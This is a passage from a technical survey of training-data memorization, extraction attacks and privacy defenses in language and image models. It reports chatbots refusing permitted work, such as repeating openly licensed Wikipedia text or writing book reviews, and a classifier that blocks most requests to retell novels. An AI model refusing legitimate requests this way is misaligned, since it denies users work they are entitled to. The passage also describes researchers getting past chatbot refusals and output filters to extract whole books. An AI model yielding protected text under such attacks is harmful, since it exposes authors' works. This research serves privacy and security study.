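The researchers tested allowances from 0.1 to 20 for responses of up to 200 tokens. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 20%, an allowance of 0.1 limits the chance of copying the whole passage to about 6%, and an allowance of 0.5 limits it to about 31%. At 1.6 or more, the guarantee places almost no limit on that chance. The budget also resets with each response, so an attacker could try to extract a long document piece by piece.

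The researchers measured copying by having models continue excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They compared the methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model. Factuality is the share of supported claims in generated biographies, and fluency is a score out of 5. The last column gives the time per token relative to Llama alone.

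| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 | Not reported |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 | 1.1 |

Anchored Decoding preserved the most factuality and fluency, and was faster than the other methods that use two models. But CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it is meant for two equally capable models, and the test paired a strong one with a weak one. The weak model probably explains CP-Fuse's low factuality. MemFree's blocklist contained only one retrieved passage per prompt, so the test doesn't measure how a filter built from the full training data would perform.

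The method also can't protect text that the safe model has memorized. That model is "safe" only in terms of copyright, and openly licensed text can contain personal information. If both models have memorized someone's address, staying close to the safe model does not hide it.

### Protecting fine-tuning data

When a developer fine-tunes a public model on private records, the original model is a natural reference because it never trained on them. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) combines the original model with two fine-tuned models. Each private record should be absent from the training data of at least one of the two.

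An older method takes the smaller of the two fine-tuned models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers show its weakness with a vocabulary of ten tokens. One model has memorized the next token and gives it 91%, with 1% for each of the others. The other model gives every token 10%. The smaller values are 10% for the memorized token and 1% for each of the others, which total 19%. Rescaling raises the memorized token to 53%, so it is still by far the most likely.

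The SCP-Δr method first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. This prevents one very high probability from making all the others look unusually low. In the example, the memorized token then has a probability of only 15%. The method also keeps only the 20 or so most important changes that fine-tuning made to each prediction, and takes the relative probabilities of all other tokens from the original model.

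With 20 changes and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit k is at most 0.025 per token, compared with 1.66 for the older method in the ten-token example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new limit applies to the rescaled values and doesn't directly cap the actual probabilities. Segal and colleagues therefore make further assumptions about the models to derive a separate limit on what an extraction attack can learn.

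They report that SCP-Δr gave the strongest protection of the methods they tested, with no visible loss of usefulness. It runs three models of the same size for every token, which takes roughly three times the computation of one. They also found that earlier methods of this kind could be highly vulnerable to extraction, and that balancing two models as CP-Fuse does would not stop their adaptive attacks. Abad and colleagues had found CP-Fuse robust when an attacker supplied increasingly long openings of the memorized stories, but those attacks were not designed around how CP-Fuse combines its models.

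## Refusal training and other safeguards in deployed chatbots

A commercial chatbot usually has several safeguards against copying besides an output filter. Developers train the model to refuse requests for protected text and give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. They may also run separate programs that monitor users' requests.

A chatbot that refuses to recite a book may still have memorized it. In copyright disputes, companies have nonetheless pointed to these safeguards and denied that their models contain the training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Google made a similar statement.

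### What refusal training changes

Refusal training often uses pairs of responses to the same request, such as a polite refusal and a copied passage. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer the first by minimizing

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)) − log(p(copy) / p₀(copy)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives to a whole response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training moves the model from its original behavior.

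Suppose the model at first gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the copied passage 50%. If training changes these to 90% and 5%, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to 6.8. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

The model can make a copied passage less likely just by changing how it begins its response. If it starts with "I'm sorry" nine times out of ten, the passage becomes unlikely, even if the model could still recite the rest after the first few words. The refusal-training objective doesn't reward forgetting the passage, unlike methods that try to remove memorized text from the weights. A system prompt doesn't change the weights.

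Refusal training can work well against simple requests. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model memorize five out-of-copyright novels, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to refuse to continue passages from those novels. Given the openings of 200 passages, the model copied 36 continuations exactly before this training and none after. The average share of each continuation that it copied fell from 26.3% to 0.2%. The tests did not include attempts to get around the refusals.

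### Measuring how much of a book a chatbot recites

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each of 13 books and tried to get the systems to recite the rest.

The researchers' score, near-verbatim recall, allows for small changes in wording but ignores short matches that could be coincidences. It works as follows.

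1. A program finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. It joins neighboring runs with gaps of at most two words, then discards any run shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs if the gaps are at most 10 words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It counts the matching words that remain, leaving out the gaps, and divides by the number of words in the book.

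Suppose the output matches 70 words of the book, changes one, matches 45 more, changes seven, and matches another 30. The program joins all three runs and counts 145 words. If only the last 30 words had matched, the program would count none.

The score is therefore more likely to understate copying than to overstate it. It isn't suitable for measuring leaks of personal details, because a phone number or address is too short to count.

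### Results for four chatbots from 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so researchers bypassed their safeguards.

| System | Response to direct request | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of recitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
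| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Once the researchers got past Claude's initial refusal, it reproduced almost the whole book. GPT-4.1 often took 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as Claude, and it refused again at the end of the first chapter. A more intensive attack, which used more text from the books, recovered more, so GPT-4.1's low score doesn't mean that it had memorized only that chapter.

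Gemini also had an output filter that sometimes returned an empty response with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers found ways around this too. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini, the filter named the book it had detected. The filter stops the copying, but naming the book confirms that it is in the filter's reference data. This leak is similar to the side channels that Debenedetti and colleagues described.

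Recall was much lower for most other books, at 10% or less. The main exceptions were *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, of which Claude recited more than 94% each. Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% recall amounted to about 3,200 words. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published after all four systems' training data ended, and none of the systems could continue it.

The researchers used different settings for each system and usually report only the most successful run, so these results can't be used to rank the systems. The results also don't represent books in general, because an earlier study had found that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorized most of the books tested.

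The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though this may have been a routine retirement. On December 9, the attack still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, so these figures may not apply to current chatbots.

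### Fine-tuning and the disputed 90% figure

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can weaken refusal training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing task based on real books. They then gave the models descriptions of passages from 81 other books and checked whether the output copied the original wording.

The main measure was the share of a book's words that fell within a run of at least five words matching the model's output, pooled over 100 outputs per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% and never copied more than 26 words in a row. The three fine-tuned models averaged 35% on books by the author they had been fine-tuned on. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels averaged 49% on books by other authors. The highest scores were around 85% to 90%, and the longest copied passages exceeded 460 words.

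In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measure is invalid. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words to call it extraction, because a five-word phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence. The prompts also described each passage in detail, so a model could reconstruct some phrases from the description. Liu and colleagues excluded runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch phrases that the model assembled from words scattered through the prompt.

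Cooper also disputes how Liu and colleagues interpret a control experiment in which they fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories instead of real books. GPT-4o's score on *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues call the control's results "near-zero extraction" in their conference abstract. Cooper objects that 19.4% can't count as almost nothing in the control and as substantial memorization elsewhere. A better control would repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training cutoff.

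A revised version of Liu and colleagues' paper helps settle part of this dispute by comparing the models' outputs with unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, which gives a rough estimate of how much matching is coincidence. The comparison can't detect phrases reconstructed from the prompt, because the prompts didn't describe the unrelated books.

The revised paper also separates the matches by length. In the tests with Murakami's novels, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of at least 50, so these long runs covered just under 3% of the average book. But for GPT-4o, runs that long covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Fine-tuning brought back large parts of some books, but the 85–90% figures are not reliable estimates of how much.

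Cooper accepts that the long copied passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text. Earlier work that Cooper cites used fine-tuning to recover parts of news articles from ChatGPT, under the stricter standard for a match.

Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. On their measure, the version without chat training scored as high as 92%. The chat version scored 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised its score to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact percentages have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, but the large increase suggests that chat training had mostly hidden the memorized text.

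This is an impractical way to pirate a book, because the prompts require a copy of it and Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. Accidental copying may be a more realistic concern. About 40% of the word sequences longer than 20 words that the fine-tuned GPT-4o copied came from a different passage than the one in the prompt. A customer who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author's style could therefore publish copied text without knowing it.

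### Copying in ordinary use

OpenAI has said that models rarely copy training text unless someone attacks them. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* by giving chatbots 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as letters, tutorials and movie reviews. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters with the chatbots' responses, excluding text the chatbots could have copied from the prompt.

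On average, 7% to 15% of the chatbots' text was in such matches, depending on the model. Some were common phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so these percentages overstate memorization. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of at least 100 characters, and 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. One response included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

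People also repeat common phrases, so the researchers compared the chatbots with human writers on some of the same tasks. The chatbots' stories and explanations overlapped more with web text than the human ones did. The human average was high only for movie reviews, where some people had copied older reviews. The chatbots' news articles about events in their training data also overlapped almost twice as much as those about more recent events, which suggests that memorization was partly responsible.

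The researchers then tested two system prompts on some of the tasks. One was the general prompt that Anthropic used for Claude, and the other specifically told the model not to reproduce existing text. The general prompt reduced overlap slightly but barely reduced matches longer than about 100 characters. The specific prompt reduced overlap from about 16% to 6% in Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points in GPT and Claude models. A system prompt is an easy way to reduce copying on average, but with either prompt, models still sometimes copied 600 to 700 characters in a row.

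### Refusing too much

A model can't easily distinguish text it may lawfully repeat from text it may not. GPT-4.1 began reciting *Frankenstein*, which was published in 1818 and is out of copyright, but refused to continue partway through. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat text from Wikipedia, whose license allows copying. Aerni and colleagues found that some models declined even to write a book review because of copyright concerns.

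Refusals can also spread to requests that don't involve copying. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to test for this. It identifies a feature inside a model that is linked to copyright refusals, then varies the feature's strength while asking the model 30 harmless questions, such as how to water houseplants.

Alshehyari and colleagues measured the harm to users more directly. They included factual questions about the novels in the refusal training so that the model would keep answering them, but 58% of the Llama model's answers to such questions still became repetitive or incoherent. The figure was 10% to 14% when they repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

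They also left the model unchanged and added a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and can block a request before the model responds. This reduced the average share copied from 26.3% to 2.9%. It also blocked 84% of requests to describe events in the novels. The researchers intended it to block these requests because a detailed retelling might infringe copyright, but many readers and students have good reasons to ask for one.

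## How heuristic defenses compare with noisy training under adapted attacks

Several heuristic defenses described so far did well in their developers' tests but much worse once other researchers adapted an attack to them. DP-SGD has held up better against attacks, but the image classifiers trained with it were often only about 60% accurate. A developer choosing between the two needs to know which leaks less at similar accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five heuristic defenses: HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, data-free distillation and self-supervised learning.

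### What the usual tests miss

Aerni and colleagues make three complaints about earlier evaluations. One is that researchers often used weak attacks, or attacks not adapted to the defense, such as ordinary LiRA against HAMP's random scores.

Researchers also compared their defenses with poor versions of DP-SGD. In the original evaluations of the five defenses, no DP-SGD model was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Such comparisons typically used the basic 2016 algorithm and an ε of 8 or less. Current techniques can't reach high accuracy on this dataset at that ε. Aerni and colleagues argue that because a heuristic defense offers no guarantee, the DP-SGD model it is compared with doesn't need a meaningful one either. A developer can reduce the noise until the two models are about equally accurate, then measure how much each leaks.

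The remaining complaint is that even the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is an average over all members, and someone whose record is exposed isn't protected by the safety of other people's records. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defense called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, which exposes that person completely and reveals nothing about anyone else.

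Suppose a researcher tests this defense on 25,000 members, including the exposed person, and 25,000 non-members. The attacker identifies that person with certainty and has to guess about the rest. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker finds about 25 of the other members by guessing, so the TPR is 26/25,000, or 0.104%. With a perfect defense, it would be 0.1%. With ten times as many members, the TPR for this defense would fall to 0.1004%, although the exposed person would be no safer.

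### Measuring the most exposed records

Real models have a milder form of the same problem. LiRA's TPR was 99.9% on the most exposed CIFAR-10 image but about 4% on average. Aerni and colleagues needed almost 20,000 models to measure the 99.9% figure. They set a separate threshold for each image so that LiRA wrongly flagged it in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it. Each image had about 10,000 such models, so this limit allowed about ten false positives. With only 64 models, 32 would not have trained on the image, and a single false positive would already mean an FPR of about 3%.

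Training 20,000 models for every defense is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues pool results from many canaries instead.

1. The tester chooses 500 canaries that should be about as exposed as the worst record in the dataset.
2. The tester trains 64 models with the defense. Each canary goes into the training data of a random half of them, while the other 49,500 images go into all of them.
3. The tester attacks each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models.
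4. The tester combines the 32,000 guesses. Half concern non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false accusations.

The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. In the large experiment, 500 random images would have given a TPR of about 4%. Even the 500 most exposed images gave only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. A set of 500 images with random wrong labels came close to the result for the single most exposed image. Aerni and colleagues found that knowing the other 49,500 images, which an attacker normally would not, made almost no difference.

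### DP-SGD tuned for accuracy

For the comparison, Aerni and colleagues used an improved form of DP-SGD. It averages each image's gradient over eight altered copies before clipping, which gives the model more varied training data without increasing any image's influence. It uses group normalization instead of batch normalization, which mixes information between images in a batch. The final model uses a running average of the weights from training.

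They trained one version to be as private as possible while keeping at least 88% accuracy, a second to reach 91%, and a third to get as close as possible to 92%. All three used a clipping limit of 1.

| Version | Noise multiplier | Batch size | Passes over the data | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% accuracy | 0.2 | 2,048 | 200 | About 3,600 |
| 91% accuracy | 0.00625 | 64 | 16 | About 180 million |
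| Near 92% accuracy | 0.003125 | 64 | 25 | About 1.1 billion |

The next table ranks all the defenses by how many canaries an adapted attack identified. The TPRs are at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defense | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary images, standard LiRA | TPR, canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, 88% version | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, 91% version | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
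| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, near 92% | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

HAMP was the best heuristic defense at 88% accuracy, but it still leaked more than ten times as much as DP-SGD. SELENA and data-free distillation, the heuristic defenses closest in accuracy to the 91% version of DP-SGD, leaked at least 5.5 times as much as that version, although they were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate. Under the usual test, the ranking would have been very different, with data-free distillation as the best heuristic defense.

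DP-SGD loses its advantage above 91% accuracy. The third version of DP-SGD gained less than a percentage point of accuracy, but its leakage rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than that version and leaked less, though neither would be suitable for sensitive records.

Aerni and colleagues say that DP-SGD used close to the same amount of computation as the most efficient heuristic defenses. Counting altered copies, the 91% version processed each image about 128 times, compared with 200 for the undefended model. The 88% version, which had much better privacy, processed each image about 1,600 times. DP-SGD also computes a separate gradient for every image, which adds computation to both versions.

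### How a meaningless epsilon can accompany real protection

An ε of 3,600 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the attack on that model identified only 2.7% of the canaries. One reason is that Aerni and colleagues' attacker sees only the finished model's outputs, while the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every training step. The guarantee also has to cover a record that changes the model as much as clipping allows at every step.

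In the 91% version, a clipped gradient can be 160 times as large as the standard deviation of the noise in its direction. Someone watching every step could easily tell when the program used a particular record. But training took about 12,500 steps, and each record appeared in only about 16 of them. The other images also changed the weights, and later steps could overwrite part of what the model learned from the record. Clipping probably helps too, by limiting the large gradients that mislabeled images tend to produce.

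Nobody has shown how much each of these effects contributes, and Aerni and colleagues call for a theory of leakage under realistic conditions. Short training may explain part of the 91% version's result, since that version was trained for 16 passes over the data and the undefended model for 200. Short training can't explain the 88% version's result, because that version was also trained for 200 passes. A useful control would be an ordinary model trained on the same altered copies and stopped early at the same accuracy. Clipping alone isn't a dependable substitute, because it sometimes increased extraction in the language models that Noor and colleagues tested.

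Other experiments have found a similar gap between the guarantee and the measured leakage. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) reports tests of LiRA and three other attacks in four setups. With ε between about 6 and 9, all the attacks performed close to random guessing, although an ε of 6 permits a TPR of up to 40% at an FPR of 0.1%.

### Why accuracy on rare cases may require memorization

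DP-SGD's failure near 92% may reflect a limit that applies to every defense. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of many smaller groups. Photographs of birds, for example, might include gulls in flight and ostriches seen from behind. A few groups are common and many are rare, so even a large dataset contains only one example of some of them.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains one ostrich seen from behind. Memorizing its label will help the model with similar pictures later if this view appears in one of every 50,000 images in general, but is practically useless if it appears in only one of every 50 million. The training algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so to do well on the rare groups that recur, it must also memorize examples of groups that don't. It may even have to memorize a wrong label if no similar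 images suggest the right one.

Feldman proved a version of this for a simplified learning problem:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

A one-off example is the only one from its group in the training data, and τ depends on how common the groups are. In Feldman's numerical example, the dataset has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a model that doesn't memorize can still guess a tenth of these correctly. Its error is therefore about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

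Feldman measures how far a model memorizes the label y of a record x by comparing training with and without that record:

memorization = Pr[model predicts y for x, trained with x] − Pr[model predicts y for x, trained without x]

For a single record, this is also the advantage of Yeom and colleagues' simple attack, which calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. If a model gets a rare case right 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, an attacker can infer a lot about membership from the predicted label alone. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ would reduce the 95% to at most 27%. If the model can learn about the rare case only from that record, no defense can avoid this conflict between accuracy and privacy.

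Pretraining can sometimes remove that condition, because public images may include similar rare cases. That may help explain why pretraining made the CIFAR-10 model tested by Jebreel and Sánchez both more accurate and less exposed. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it's unclear how far theoretical results like Feldman's apply to typical datasets. On the other hand, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine features from memorized rare examples to handle new cases. If so, preventing memorization could reduce accuracy more than Feldman's simplified model implies.

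### How far the comparison extends

Aerni and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, which is enough to prove that a testing method can miss serious leakage, but not that DP-SGD is generally the best practical defense. The comparison was also uneven because the canary results for self-supervised learning assume that the attacker can examine the encoder, while the attacker facing DP-SGD sees only the final model's outputs.

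The planted canaries are another source of uncertainty. They matched the worst natural image in undefended models, but the researchers did not repeat the 20,000-model experiment for each defense. Against DP-SGD, they tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result. They used LiRA because they knew of no better attack for that setting, but a stronger one could reduce DP-SGD's lead.

The comparison also left out strong ordinary regularization, which may be the strongest alternative to DP-SGD. The regularized CIFAR-10 model in Jebreel and Sánchez's study was 94.1% accurate and had an average TPR of 2.7%. DP-SGD had an average TPR of 2.2% at 91.1% accuracy and 4.8% at 91.9%. The experiments used different networks and amounts of data, but judging only by average TPR, regularization looks better than DP-SGD at about 92% accuracy.

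But some individual images probably remain exposed. In the 12 repeated runs described earlier, Jebreel and Sánchez also counted the images that LiRA flagged in at least half of the models trained on them and in none of the models trained without them. 401 images met this standard in at least one run, but none did in all 12. Strong regularization therefore doesn't protect every record, though chance affects which ones it leaves exposed. Attacking a strongly regularized model with 500 mislabeled canaries would allow a much better comparison with DP-SGD.

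DP-SGD has also resisted newer attacks on other kinds of model. *DIME* (2026) tested five membership attacks on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It trained the models on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, none of whom appeared in the non-member photographs. Every attack, including a new one that clearly beat the others on undefended models, fell to nearly chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10. But models trained with that much noise on so few photographs may have learned little that they could leak, and the attack results don't show whether they could still generate good images.

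### Is the leakage worth the cost of preventing it?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify losing accuracy to differential privacy. They reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. To count as a realistic threat, an attack had to meet four conditions:

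- The target model's training and test accuracy differ by at most 10 percentage points.
- Its test accuracy is within 5% of the best known.
- At least 95% of the attacker's accusations are correct when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack takes a reasonable amount of computation.

No attack met all four standards. The model was too overfitted in 27 of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge, and its accuracy was too far below the best known in 38 of 50. LiRA met the standard for correct accusations on CIFAR-10, but it failed because it required too much computation and its target model was only 90% accurate, compared with a record of 99.5%.

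These are good reasons not to treat benchmark results as estimates of everyday risk, but the conditions can also exclude real threats. The most accurate image models usually depend on pretraining with large outside datasets, and a hospital may have no similar public data. The review also classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. Tang and colleagues trained an undefended CIFAR-100 model in 1.8 hours on one graphics processor, so an attacker could train 64 shadow models of that size in about five days.

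Jebreel and colleagues also describe a paradox. If the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker can't be certain that a matching record belongs to the target, but if the data cover everyone, membership reveals nothing new. The paradox applies when the attacker knows only a few details that several people share. It doesn't apply to the patient in the hospital example, whose insurer already holds a detailed and probably unique medical record. For that patient, membership reveals the diagnosis even if the hospital treats only a small share of the people who have the disease.

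Their point about accuracy is stronger. They warn that in medicine, even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly in diagnosing rare diseases. Feldman's argument implies that preventing memorization should reduce accuracy most on rare cases, which makes this more worrying. A developer therefore has to weigh harm to patients with unusual conditions against the risk of exposing those patients' records.

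Some reviews compare defenses without measuring exposure. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It compares defenses by the model's accuracy with and without an attack, and highlights those that barely reduce accuracy. Those figures can show that a defense preserves accuracy, but not how well it protects the most exposed record.

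### Combining defenses against extraction

Aerni and colleagues' results concern membership inference, and Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) proved in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a limit on membership inference does not imply a limit on extraction, or the reverse. Differential privacy limits how much a record can change the probability of an output, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a model that never trained on a form letter would write the letter's next line 40% of the time. Differential privacy allows a model that did train on the letter to write that line at least as often. This matters more for copyright than for privacy, since text that the model would have written anyway reveals little about the record.

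One way to measure extraction directly is to estimate how many attempts a very well-informed attacker would need. Text has an extraction level of b if the attacker needs about 2^b attempts on average.

1. The tester gives the model all the text before each token and notes the correct token's rank r among the model's predictions.
2. If the attacker can restrict the model to its r most likely tokens and make them about equally probable, the correct token has a chance of about 1/r.
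3. The tester multiplies these chances over the whole passage.

For a five-token password with ranks of 1, 2, 1, 4 and 4, the chance is 1/32, so b is 5. A real attacker would not know the ranks and would usually need more attempts. If the service reveals only the top few tokens, the tester uses the model's ordinary probability for any token outside that group.

Liu and colleagues applied this measure to passages from books, using versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They counted a passage as extractable if b was at most 32, which corresponds to about 4 billion attempts. 20% of passages were extractable from the original model, compared with 0.4% from a version trained both to follow instructions and to avoid copying text word for word. Also limiting access to the model's token probabilities reduced the figure to 0.03%.

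These defenses work well together because they act on different parts of the system. Extra training makes the correct tokens less likely, and limited access makes it harder for an attacker to exploit those that remain fairly likely. But the test used only the original text as prompts. Liu and colleagues found that optimized prompts offered little advantage on GPT-2, though a chatbot may respond differently. Fine-tuning could also bring back some of the hidden text, as it did in the chatbots described earlier. The study gives no figures for how much the combined defenses reduce the models' usefulness.

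It also doesn't compare the combination with DP-SGD on the same model. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on corporate emails with DP-SGD. This reduced extraction, but lowering ε further helped little, especially for passages of only ten tokens.

Liu and colleagues also warn that aggressive deduplication could backfire by making the remaining passages more distinctive. They infer this from a correlation between distinctiveness and extraction risk, and did not test deduplication itself. Lee's and Kandpal's teams compared models trained with and without duplicates, and their experiments are much stronger evidence that deduplication reduces copying overall.

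Combining a heuristic defense with DP-SGD can protect against both kinds of leakage. In Lukas and colleagues' tests on court cases, scrubbing alone allowed membership inference. Adding DP-SGD stopped it without raising perplexity further.
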